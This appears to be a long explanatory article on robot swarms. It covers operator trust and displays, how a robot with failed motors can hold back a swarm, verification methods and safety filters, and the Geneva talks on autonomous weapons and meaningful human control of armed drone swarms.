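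Software could perhaps warn operators who are relying on appearances. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, built models that predict an operator's trust with up to 40 per cent less error than an earlier model. But predicting trust doesn't show whether the trust is justified, so a warning system would need a separate measure of how well the mission is going.

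### What an outline and a centre leave out

If people perceive a swarm as a whole, a display could show them the whole directly. Walker compared four displays in his prediction experiment. The scores are averages over all three behaviours.

| What the screen showed | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| Every robot's position and heading | 50.5% |
| An outline around the swarm, a second around its middle half, and its centre | 51.2% |
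| Up to eight robots on the swarm's edge | 45.5% |
| A selection of robots spread through the swarm | 46.9% |

The outlines worked as well as the full display and required far less data, which helps when radio capacity is limited. For 256 robots, the full display needs 768 numbers per update and the outlines need 34. Participants still preferred to see every robot.

Outlines were also good enough for steering. In a third experiment, 21 people guided 256 flocking robots around obstacles to a goal. They took about as long with the outlines, or with a display of robots spread through the swarm, as with the full display. Only the display of edge robots slowed them down. During pauses, Walker asked them to draw the swarm's outline and average heading. With the outlines, they judged position as well as with the full display, but they were worse at judging heading, which the outlines didn't show.

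People who judged position and heading more accurately reached the goal only slightly sooner. Accuracy accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences in their times, so rough estimates were enough for this task.

Sometimes an operator can get only a summary of the swarm's state. For example, medical microrobots are too small for a clinical MRI scanner to show individually. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017) describes a controller for such cases that uses only the group's average position and spread. The controller made a group of small robots push an object to a goal, although every robot received the same command.

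However, a summary can hide a single faulty robot or be distorted by it. Suppose 255 robots are spread evenly between 0 and 20 metres along a line, and one more has strayed to 60 metres. Their average position is about 10.2 metres, compared with 10 metres without the stray. Walker's display placed the centre halfway between the two outermost robots, which in this case would be at 30 metres, where there are no robots. The second outline would help, because it would still surround the main group. But if a robot's camera failed and the robot kept its place in the flock, neither the centre nor the outlines would change.

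Average heading has a similar weakness. If half of a swarm flies north and half flies east, the average is north-east, the same as if the whole swarm were flying that way. An arrow showing the average would stay steady, so the operator could not tell from it that the swarm was splitting in two.

The commanders at Fort Campbell met this problem when they had to find single blocked drones. In the study *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), 50 online participants watched videos of drones, decided whether a fault had occurred, picked out the faulty drones, and rated their trust in the swarm and in particular drones separately. Researchers could use this method to find out which faults people miss when they see only a summary, by showing the same faults with and without the individual drones.

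### When more information doesn't help

Walker's last experiment suggests that designers should be careful about adding detail to a summary. Twenty-two people searched for targets with 32 simulated robots. One group saw the robots, the map and the number of targets found. The other group also saw lines between robots that could communicate, and a graph at the side of the screen showing the swarm's size and recent finds. The lines should have helped, because they show where a swarm is about to break apart.

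The group with more information did not find significantly more targets. In questionnaires after the trials, it also reported a higher workload and less trust. This group saw more targets and covered more ground, although neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't support Walker's conclusion that the additions worsened performance.

Participants told Walker that the extra material was unnecessary or distracting. He suggests, but did not test, drawing such information on the swarm itself, for instance as a cone that widens as the robots' headings diverge. Lower trust may also have been partly justified, since people who could see weak connections had reason to be wary.

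Faults did not clearly affect people's trust either. In some of the five-minute trials, the software weakened the robots' tendency to align with one another five times. Trust ratings were not significantly lower in these trials. Participants may have missed the faults, or noticed them and seen that they did little harm, since the number of targets found also did not fall significantly.

Recent work has simplified the operator's display while still showing each robot. In 2025, Wattearachchi and colleagues tested a tablet interface that showed working robots in dark blue, disabled ones in light blue and trapped ones in yellow. A user could spot a trapped robot by its colour and free it by swiping nearby. This works with 20 robots, but a single yellow dot would be easier to overlook among thousands.

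*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for measuring both what operators know about the swarm and how well they perform. It draws on the established methods of interrupting the task to ask operators factual questions about the situation and having them rate their own awareness. Using both is sensible because an operator who has mistaken a tidy swarm for a successful one might rate their awareness highly but get the facts wrong.

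Software could explain a swarm's behaviour in words instead of adding to the display. Walker cites an experiment in which a single simulated robot explained its decisions to a human partner. The explanations increased trust when the robot was reliable, but did not improve performance. Explaining a swarm may be harder. A single robot that turns back can report that its battery is low, but a swarm may drift east because of hundreds of small adjustments between neighbours, none of which was a decision to go east.

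## How one faulty robot can hold back a whole swarm

A swarm can stop moving even when almost every robot works perfectly. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, analysed how this happens in a swarm that drives towards a beacon and surrounds it. They suggested marine robots might one day contain oil pollution this way.

### Rules that keep the swarm together

The robots in this swarm have no information about their own positions. Unlike robots that follow the flocking rule described earlier, they also don't measure their neighbours' positions or speeds. Each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity over a short-range radio, along with the identities of the robots whose signals it receives. By default, it drives straight ahead and avoids obstacles.

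If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. If the number is no higher than a threshold β, usually 2 or 3, the robot is probably leaving the swarm, so it turns 180 degrees. Once it has more connections, it picks a new direction at random.

A robot that senses the beacon sets β to infinity, so it turns back whenever it loses contact with any neighbour. Robots that can't sense the beacon keep β low. This difference in movement carries the whole swarm towards the beacon.

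If one robot's motors fail but its radio still works, it keeps broadcasting as the others move away. With β = 2, a robot that loses the faulty robot's signal drives on if five of its neighbours can still receive it. As more robots move out of range, that number falls. Once it is two or fewer, the next robot to lose the signal turns round and drives back towards the faulty robot. Robots that sense the beacon turn back every time. Winfield and Nembrini call this effect "anchoring", and it can slow or stop the swarm.

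Every healthy robot has followed its rules. The rules are meant to keep robots from getting lost, and a robot with dead motors sends the same radio messages as a working one.

A robot that loses all power does much less harm. Its neighbours may turn round once when its signal disappears, but after that it is only an obstacle. Winfield and Nembrini considered how six kinds of fault would affect five group behaviours, such as staying together and surrounding the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm and 9 had minor effects. In the 6 serious ones, failed motors or a failed control system left a robot stuck in place but still switched on.

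### Ten robots and a beacon

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested the effect with ten e-pucks, which are small laboratory robots. The robots followed a modified set of rules that used infrared light instead of radio. Each robot flashed, and any robot that had not needed to avoid another for 2.5 seconds turned towards the flashing around it. Robots with a clear view of the beacon kept a slightly larger distance from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others. Because most of those neighbours were behind them, the robots at the front edged forward and the rest followed. The swarm moved about 12 centimetres a minute and needed at least five robots to move towards the beacon.

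The researchers then deliberately made robots fail and measured how long the swarm took to leave them behind. They ran each case ten times.

| Fault | Average time to leave the faulty robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot, complete failure | 387 seconds |
| Two robots, complete failure | 453 seconds |
| One robot, motors only | 879 seconds |
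| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 seconds (the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs) |

A robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by about one minute, while a robot that lost only its motors delayed it by about nine. When two robots had failed motors, up to three healthy ones stayed behind with them, even in runs where the rest reached the beacon.

In a blog post about one such trial, Winfield (2008) described how eight working robots eventually pulled free of two with failed motors. He saw this as evidence of very high fault tolerance, because a fifth of the swarm had failed. But across the full set of trials, the swarm broke down in four runs out of ten.

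### Faults in larger swarms

It may seem that a larger swarm should cope better because it has more robots to spare. But suppose each robot has a 1 per cent chance of a motor-only fault during a mission, the faults are independent, and one is enough to hold back the group. The swarm then avoids the problem only if every robot does:

$$P(\text{no such fault}) = 0.99^N$$

This is about 90 per cent with 10 robots and 37 per cent with 100.

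Winfield and Nembrini used the same reasoning in a formula that also covers all the robots failing completely. With a 0.1 per cent chance of a motor fault and a 10 per cent chance of complete failure, the most reliable swarm would have only three or four robots. That is too few for the group behaviour to work, and they advised caution about the result.

The ten e-pucks always got away from a single robot with failed motors, so the assumption that one fault is enough to make a swarm fail was too strict for them. If a swarm can tolerate faults in a tenth of its members, 10 robots with the same 1 per cent risk each have a 99.6 per cent chance of success as a group. A larger swarm is then safer, because with 100 robots the chance of more than ten faults is less than one in a hundred million.

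However, robots can also fail while the swarm is still trying to pull free, and Bjerknes and Winfield argue that a larger swarm needs longer to do so. Its diameter *d* grows with the square root of the number of robots, and its speed *v* falls with the square root of that number. On average, it has to travel half its diameter to leave a faulty robot behind:

$$t = \frac{d}{2v} \propto \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1/\sqrt{N}} = N$$

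Ten robots needed 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot. In the model, the time grows in proportion to the number of robots, so a swarm of 40 needs about 59 minutes. The researchers assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots. Each robot therefore has an 11.5 per cent chance of failing within 59 minutes. On average, 4.6 of the 40 robots would fail, but the swarm can tolerate only 4 failures, and its reliability in the model is about 0.5. If robots ran for 24 hours on average before failing, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 would grow from 20 robots to 70.

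These sizes are uncertain because the model treats every failure as a motor-only fault, which is pessimistic, and the tolerance of one in ten comes from experiments with ten robots. The argument applies only to swarms that have to stay together to do their work. If robots search separate strips of a wood, one that stops leaves a gap in the search but doesn't hold the others back.

### Finding the faulty robot

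If the other robots detected nine out of ten motor faults and ignored those robots, the risk per robot would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A swarm of 100 would then have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the problem, the same as a swarm of 10 without fault detection. Winfield and Nembrini proposed a similar approach and compared it to an immune response.

It is hard to tell which robot is faulty. Bjerknes and Winfield mention earlier work in which robots flashed in time with one another, like fireflies, and working robots found and removed failed ones. But a robot with dead motors might still flash normally. Shefi and colleagues note that a robot that knows its own speed and heading can in principle estimate its neighbours' velocities, which would reveal one that had stopped. However, a healthy robot may also stop, for instance to let another pass, and a false alarm would deprive the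 swarm of a working robot.

*Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) deals with faults that come and go. The robots maintain backup connections and use a statistical test to compare information that arrives by different paths. If the test detects a fault, the robots send messages by another route until the fault clears. In tests, the faults no longer kept the robots from getting into formation, and false alarms were rare. The method requires a lasting network with more than one path. It looks for inconsistent information, so it would probably miss a stationary robot that reported its position correctly.

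Maintenance can prevent some faults. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that many faults develop gradually and proposes dealing with them before they affect the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as reacting after a fault.

Tests of fault tolerance often use the harmless kind of failure, in which a robot stops working altogether. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), the researchers shut robots down by remote control, and the remaining robots reorganised themselves and continued the mission. A simulated swarm of 65 robots also recovered in every trial. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) treats failed robots as unavailable, so they no longer move or take part in the task. It states that its tests are not an exhaustive worst-case guarantee. Such tests show that a swarm can continue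 without a missing robot, but not that it can escape the influence of a faulty one that still affects the others.

### Why testing each robot doesn't verify the swarm

An engineer who tested the beacon robots one at a time would find nothing wrong with their rules, because each robot turns back when it loses contact, as it should. The problem appears only when several healthy robots interact with a faulty one. As Verbruggen warned, checking each robot therefore doesn't verify the group. Errors in emergent behaviour are also hard to reproduce, which makes them hard to correct.

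Checking every combination of robot states soon becomes unmanageable, a problem computer scientists call state-space explosion. If each of 20 robots can be in 10 states, the swarm has 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years, and one more robot would multiply that by ten.

In model checking, software explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach and tests whether the model meets a requirement. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, applied it to a simpler version of the rules for staying together. They placed three robots on a grid of 8 by 8 cells. In one model, each robot could be in any of 64 cells, face four directions and have two motion settings, which makes 512 combinations. Three robots, plus a variable for whose turn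 it was to move, gave

$$512^3 \times 3 \approx 403\ \text{million states}$$

The robots could actually reach only about 1.1 million of these, but the number still rises steeply with each additional robot.

All robots were required to be connected eventually. The software found a case in which this never happened, although no robot was faulty. On a grid of 5 by 5 cells whose edges joined up, one of the three robots lost contact, and all three then drove south forever.

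Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states by describing the other robots' positions relative to one reference robot. On a 6-by-6 grid, this cut the checking time for three robots from almost ten hours to seven minutes. With four robots, the check still exceeded the five-day limit, although the software found a counterexample when the researchers restricted the starting positions.

A completed check covers everything that can happen in the model, but its result applies to real robots only if the model describes them correctly. Two models of the same rules gave different answers, and the researchers could not yet say whether either was wrong.

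Model checking can also include faults. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a method by Kouvaros and Lomuscio that adds faulty robots to a model of the same rules and determines the ratio of faulty to working robots. For the beacon swarm, this kind of analysis could replace the guess that one faulty robot is enough to hold it back, or that one in ten is tolerable.

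### Simulation, probabilities and designed properties

Simulations can include many robots, sensor noise and slipping wheels, but they provide evidence only about the conditions tested. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. Simulations also will not reveal anchoring unless some runs include a robot whose motors have failed but whose radio still works. *AERoS* (2023), a procedure for assessing the safety of emergent behaviour, suggests testing motor faults in simulation or with real robots, because a faulty wheel's movement is hard to model formally.

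Real-world tests remain rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarm control, verification and task management. Only 8 per cent included outdoor experiments, and 1 per cent used more than three drones outdoors.

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a model is to meet a requirement. This is often more useful than knowing whether failure is possible. For example, the robots that drove south forever could do so only if their random choices kept turning out badly. The calculated probability is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model, so *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) builds its formal models using data from simulations and tests the swarm in more detailed simulations and on real robots.

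*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that earlier researchers who modelled each robot's controller in detail found this kind of checking feasible only for fewer than four robots. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) describes a shortcut for identical robots, which is to count how many are in each state instead of tracking each one. For 20 robots with 10 states each, this reduces 10²⁰ combinations to about 10 million. But anchoring depends on which robots are near one another, and the counts don't include that information.

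Designers can also start with the result they want. *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024) describes a four-step method called property-driven design. Designers state the properties the swarm should have, build a model and check it against them, turn the model into a program for simulation, and then test it on real robots. They might require the beacon swarm to arrive within an hour in 99 per cent of missions, even if one robot's motors fail. The method can show that the model meets this requirement, but people still have to write the robots' programs and can make mistakes when they do. Designers also have to think of motor faults when they state the properties, because the method won't add them.

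*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reports a trend towards using software to derive the controller from the requirements, with a guaranteed probability that the controller will meet them. That guarantee also applies to the model.

Miyauchi uses supervisory control theory, in which designers list the events that can occur and the rules for what may follow them. Software then generates a controller that allows only sequences that follow those rules. In simulation, he used it to control up to 144 robots that kept up to six operators connected.

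In the beacon swarm, designers could add a rule that a robot must stop broadcasting when its wheels stop responding. This would make the most harmful fault harmless. The controller could guarantee that the robot follows the rule, as long as a working sensor reports the wheel fault.

### Limits enforced during operation

Designers can have software block particular actions while a swarm is running, instead of predicting everything the swarm might do. Phillips and colleagues did this with eight drones outdoors. Each drone calculates a box containing every place it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in satellite positioning, and broadcasts it. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it acts to avoid a collision.

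Calculating, sending and comparing the boxes took about half a second, mostly because of the radio. Two drones flying towards each other at 5 metres per second each would get 5 metres closer in that time. Each could cover 20 metres in four seconds, so their boxes would start to overlap when they were about 40 metres apart.

The researchers made 140 individual drone flights, including six flights with all eight drones, and report that the swarm avoided all collisions. The protection depends on messages arriving in time and on the drones moving roughly as the model predicts. Larger boxes are safer if the model is imprecise, but they cause more false alarms.

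Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use a different kind of limit for robots that learn their rules by trial and error. A program called a safety filter examines each action a robot is about to take and changes it as little as possible to prevent a collision. For two robots of radius *r*, it calculates how much room is left beyond a safety margin ρ:

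$$h = \text{distance between centres} - (2r + \rho)$$

The filter then requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The closer two robots are, the more slowly they may approach each other. If α is 1 per second, they may approach at up to 1 metre per second when *h* is 1 metre, but only at up to 10 centimetres per second when *h* is 10 centimetres. When *h* is zero, they may not get any closer.

If the robots start outside the margin and can change their velocity instantly, the filter guarantees that they stay outside it. With robots that need time to brake, the filter may find no action that meets every condition, so it can relax the conditions slightly. It also needs every robot's state and intended action. For 20 robots, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each control step.

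### When the robots have learned their own rules

Using the filter only during training would save time and communication, but it can lead to frequent collisions. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained robots with a standard learning method and then removed the filter, the robots collided in 98 per cent of trials. During training, the filter had corrected dangerous actions before they could do harm, so the robots had not learned to avoid such actions.

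Their own method learns only from the corrected actions. It also generates artificial near-collisions and trains the robots to copy what the filter would do. After training, each robot acts on what it senses nearby, without using the filter or communicating with the others.

No robots collided in 1,800 simulated trials with one or three robots. If the trials were independent, that result is consistent with a collision rate of up to about one in 600. Versions that received information about the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3 per cent of trials in one setting. Rules learned with three robots worked without collisions for up to eight. They also ran with 20, but the no-collision claim doesn't cover that number. The researchers also flew up to five real drones.

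Suppose a learned rule sometimes lets robots approach faster than permitted, but never by more than 5 centimetres per second. With α at 1 per second, the robots can then provably enter the safety margin by at most 5 centimetres, however long they run. This proof again assumes that robots can change velocity instantly. A further result limits the probability of a collision, but only if the training situations cover those the robots meet in use, so training with three robots may not prepare them for a crowd of 20.

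### Unpredictable in detail but kept within bounds

The people in Walker's experiments often misjudged where the swarm would end up, even when every robot followed its rule. Firm limits on particular kinds of harm are still possible when movement is unpredictable. Collision software can keep eight drones apart when the operator can't predict each drone's path, and robots can be kept inside a boundary as long as they know where they are and can stop. These limits depend on working sensors and motors.

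However, an anchored swarm can obey all these limits. Its robots may circle a faulty member for an hour without colliding or leaving the permitted area. Engineers distinguish safety requirements, which rule out unwanted events, from liveness requirements, which require a wanted event to happen eventually. Collision limits cover only safety. In the most crowded scenes, Gadipudi and colleagues' locally sensing robots had no collisions, but about 5 to 7 per cent did not reach their goals.

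Designers could also set a limit on delay. The e-puck swarm normally moved about 1.2 metres in ten minutes, so software that tracked its position could alert the operator if it moved less than 0.6 metres in that time. Some alerts would be false, because the swarm's progress varied considerably even without faults. But the software could show that the swarm needed help without predicting the robots' paths or identifying the faulty one.

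## Applying rules on autonomous weapons to swarms: the talks in Geneva

Software can keep robots apart or raise an alarm when a swarm stops making progress, but whether an army may use an armed swarm that its operator only partly controls is a legal question. Diplomats have discussed it in Geneva since 2014 as part of talks on autonomous weapons, although Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that swarms have been only a marginal topic there.

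### The forum and the outcome in November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties include all major military powers, as the Netherlands Permanent Representation's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes. Rules agreed under the CCW could therefore bind the countries that build most of these weapons. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

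Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes how the parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of an "instrument", leaving open whether it would be a binding treaty or something weaker.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate welcomed the report but said a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted.

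The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Ukraine, whose army already uses small groups of coordinating drones, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

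After a night of negotiations, the parties agreed on a compromise early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Some observers and former military officers want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW, where Russia could not block a text. Russia calls other forums counterproductive. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter, but it would not bind states that refused to join, which might include the largest producers of armed swarms.

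### What "meaningful human control" was meant to require

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite a 2013 paper by the British organisation Article 36 for the phrase "meaningful human control". People who use the phrase usually want operators and commanders to control how a weapon operates, or to make the final decision to attack. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control that is only formal. For example, someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has formally decided to attack, but doesn't know what the target is.

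States have never agreed on exactly what "meaningful human control" requires. Suppose a commander draws a box on a map at six in the morning and orders drones to destroy any tank inside it until noon. The commander has arguably decided on every attack, because each one follows from the order. But if the drones hit a tank at half past eleven that nobody knew was there, one could also say that nobody decided to destroy it. A swarm makes this disagreement harder to resolve, because the robots also select which of them attacks. The chair of a 2016 meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) concluded that it was unclear how people could maintain meaningful human control over swarms of autonomous weapons.

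Governments also have different interests in a definition. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Austria feared that many national interpretations would undermine the law.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its Department of Defense regulates autonomy in weapons through Directive 3000.09 (version of 25 January 2023, cited in Sari, 2026). In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the American delegation explained that the definitions in the department's policy focus on whether users can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets. A swarm with reliable software could meet such a test even if its operator made few decisions during the mission.

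### The negotiating text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Delegations revised this draft, dated 18 December 2025, before adopting the final report. The draft recommends that states limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own, and ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change the mission's parameters without human intervention. It prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

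The December draft doesn't mention swarms. It describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and other components, so ten coordinating drones could count as a single weapon. It is unclear whether ten drones hitting one truck would count as one attack or ten, so a limit of five attacks might allow all ten strikes or only five.

Drafts of the text have not always required weapons to be predictable. After a consultation in January 2026, Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported that some participants regretted the loss of earlier language on predictable and reliable weapons. By August, paragraph 39(c) of the draft again included such requirements, according to a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC (2026)). When the chair presented the final report, he described a requirement that people can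 understand the weapons' use and expected effects.

Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair also explained how to read paragraph 25, which describes the weapons covered. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the description depends on what a weapon can do, not what its designers intended. He also distinguished between personnel picking out a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, and personnel specifying a category and letting the weapon choose objects within it. A weapon that chooses within a category is still an autonomous weapon under the paragraph.

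### One confirmation and ten drones

Rostec (2026), Russia's state defence corporation, reported in April that it had tested a swarm of loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then fly into it. The first drone to detect a target sent its data to the others. A human operator confirmed the target before the drones attacked it. Rostec says one operator can control ten drones at a time. A neural network identifies targets, sets the order of attack and picks a drone to record it.

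This was a preliminary test against practice targets on a proving ground, and the only account comes from the developer. Rostec doesn't say what the operator saw before confirming, how often the network misidentified objects or whether the operator could still call off the attack.

The network already finds and identifies targets by itself. If changing a setting would let the drones attack without waiting for confirmation, they would be capable of finding, identifying and attacking targets without an operator. On the chair's reading of paragraph 25, the swarm would then be an autonomous weapon even when its operator confirmed every target.

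Either way, the army using it would have to follow the law of armed conflict. The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

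Suppose the operator confirms an army truck parked beside a field. Nine drones are to attack it, one every 20 seconds, while a tenth records. If the truck drives off at 36 kilometres an hour, it will be 600 metres away after a minute. As long as the drones keep it in view, it is still the truck the operator confirmed. If they lose it behind some houses and the network finds a similar truck on the other side, the software has chosen that truck because it fits a category, and the operator has not confirmed it. Even if it is the same truck, the operator weighed the danger to civilians beside a field, not in a village street. As a precaution, the software could cancel the approval once the truck had moved 100 metres, so the operator would have to look again.

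Now suppose the truck stays put, and after the first explosion people run over from a farm to help the driver. The truck is still a lawful target, but the expected harm has risen and the expected advantage has probably fallen. If each drone has an even chance of destroying the truck, the first four have a 94 per cent chance of doing so. The fifth would find the truck intact only one time in 16, but it would be as dangerous to anyone nearby as the first. Someone should therefore check after each hit whether another is needed, rather than only approving the attack as a whole. The recording drone might make this possible if its pictures reached the operator within 20 seconds.

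If a drone fails and another takes its place, the approval may well still apply, because the attack's legality depends on whom it harms, not on which drone carries it out. But the replacement can change the harm, for example by carrying a larger warhead or approaching over a school. If the recording drone becomes an attacker, nobody can check the result. Reassigning roles also doesn't correct a mistaken identification. All ten drones work from the first drone's data, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that the object is an army truck.

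It is debatable whether swapping roles changes the mission's parameters. Turkey stated for the record that it understands the final text to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On that view, an operator who had approved any of the ten drones and any approach route would not need to approve a swap, but one who had chosen a small warhead because of nearby houses would.

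If contact ends after the confirmation, what the drones do next depends on their lost-link behaviour. The operator's judgement about the target and the civilians is still based on what the screen showed at the confirmation. This isn't unlawful in itself, since gunners can't recall a shell either. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition can keep circling as the scene changes. Precautions that could normally be taken during the attack therefore have to be taken beforehand, for example by putting a time limit on the approval.

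The December draft recommends that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon be able to destroy or deactivate itself. Because of the "or", a drone that blew itself up after ten minutes would comply even if nobody could stop it before then.

### How much control is enough?

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, comes closest to demanding a human decision on every attack. It argues that no algorithm can recognise someone as human or understand what it means to end a life, so people must decide whether to kill. An operator could do this without steering each drone. In the Rostec test, one confirmation covered ten drones, and an operator could confirm every new target the same way.

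The strongest reply is that confirmation loses its value when there are many targets and little time. An operator who has five seconds for each target may approve whatever the network suggests, and the army can then point to a human decision that added nothing. During a mass attack, soldiers defended by the swarm may also die while it waits for each confirmation. Campaigners can answer that an army short of time should use fewer drones or more operators.

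Turkey takes the view that people can exercise control by setting limits beforehand. It said the final text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The limits on targets, area and duration in the December draft fit this view, although Turkey opposes making the text a step towards a binding treaty. Such limits suit swarms because an operator can set them for the whole group at once, and they still apply if the link fails, provided the drones can determine their position.

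However, limits protect civilians only if the person who sets them knows who is inside the area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone maker described a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, flew towards the front and killed two Russian soldiers. Such an order could comply with the duty of distinction if the area held only soldiers. But the drones had no instruction to spare civilians, such as a family coming out of a cellar for water, if any had been there.

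The ICRC supports such limits but also wants prohibitions. It has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict, and ICRC (2026) also recommends prohibiting those that target people directly. Under its recommendations, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian lorry carrying ammunition would not qualify, since only its use makes it military. At the January consultation, one delegation proposed banning both unpredictable weapons and those that don't allow meaningful human control.

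None of these proposals would ban all swarms, and it is hard to say which ones they would ban. An expert interviewed by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli considered swarms inherently unpredictable and therefore beyond appropriate control. If the rule required people to predict each drone's path, it would ban almost every decentralised swarm. If it only required them to know that no drone would leave the area or attack anything but a tank, a swarm could comply even if its drones flew unpredictable paths. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, because the law is meant to protect civilians from attack, whatever paths the drones take. But it relies on drones reliably recognising tanks in smoke, under camouflage and among farm vehicles.

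A ban on swarms that nobody can stop would be easier to apply, since testers can check whether drones obey a stop command. But an enemy can jam that command, and if drones complied with the ban by aborting whenever they lost contact, the enemy could easily repel them by jamming. Armies are unlikely to accept that weakness in attacks on air defences, where Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that resilience and speed may matter most. They suggest that predictability may matter more against softer targets.

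### Looking beyond the operator

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think the talks have focused too narrowly on the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target. In an army, strategic commanders translate political aims into military objectives, operational commanders turn these into tasks, and tactical commanders direct the units. Analysts and targeting specialists decide which possible targets reach a commander.

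With the Rostec swarm, several people may have shaped the attack before the operator saw the truck. Someone sent the drones to that area, someone decided that trucks were worth attacking, and someone estimated how many civilians lived nearby. Designers also determined how the drones divide up an attack, much as designers set the tactics in the American OFFSET exercises. If the estimate of civilians was wrong, even a more careful operator might not have noticed. Rules that apply only to the operator's confirmation would not cover this error.

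Spreading control so widely is risky because a government could list a dozen people who each made some decision and still be unable to name anyone who checked whether a particular truck was a lawful target. Looking at the whole chain of decisions therefore helps most when each person in it has a definite task, such as confirming that the estimate of how many civilians are present is less than a day old.

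### Reviewing a swarm before it goes into service

States can also conduct a legal review before they use a weapon, to determine whether the law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. Under the December draft, states should conduct these reviews and repeat them after changes that significantly affect how the weapon selects targets or what effects it has. Each state reviews its own weapons and can choose whether to share its methods with others.

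Reviewers can test a few rifles and assume that the rest behave alike, but testing individual robots doesn't verify a swarm. They need evidence about the whole swarm, at the size and in the conditions the army plans for. A review of ten drones might show little about how fifty would behave. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add that tests should account for what an enemy might do and what would happen if people lost control.

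Software updates make it hard to decide when a new review is due. At Fort Campbell, Northrop Grumman's team rewrote its landing tactic in two hours and used it the same day. A landing rule doesn't affect targets, so under the draft it would probably not need another review, but a similarly short change to the rule for dividing up targets might need one. If an army waited months for lawyers, it could miss the benefit of quick updates, but if it skipped the review, it would be using a weapon that nobody had assessed. Reviewers could approve a range of settings in advance and require a new review only for changes outside that range.

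### Who answers for an attack that went wrong?

States broadly agree that responsibility stays with people, though this doesn't settle which person is responsible. The American delegation argued in 2020 that people don't escape responsibility for their decisions by using a weapon with autonomous functions. In *Box V* (2026), a statement from the March session, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to machines.

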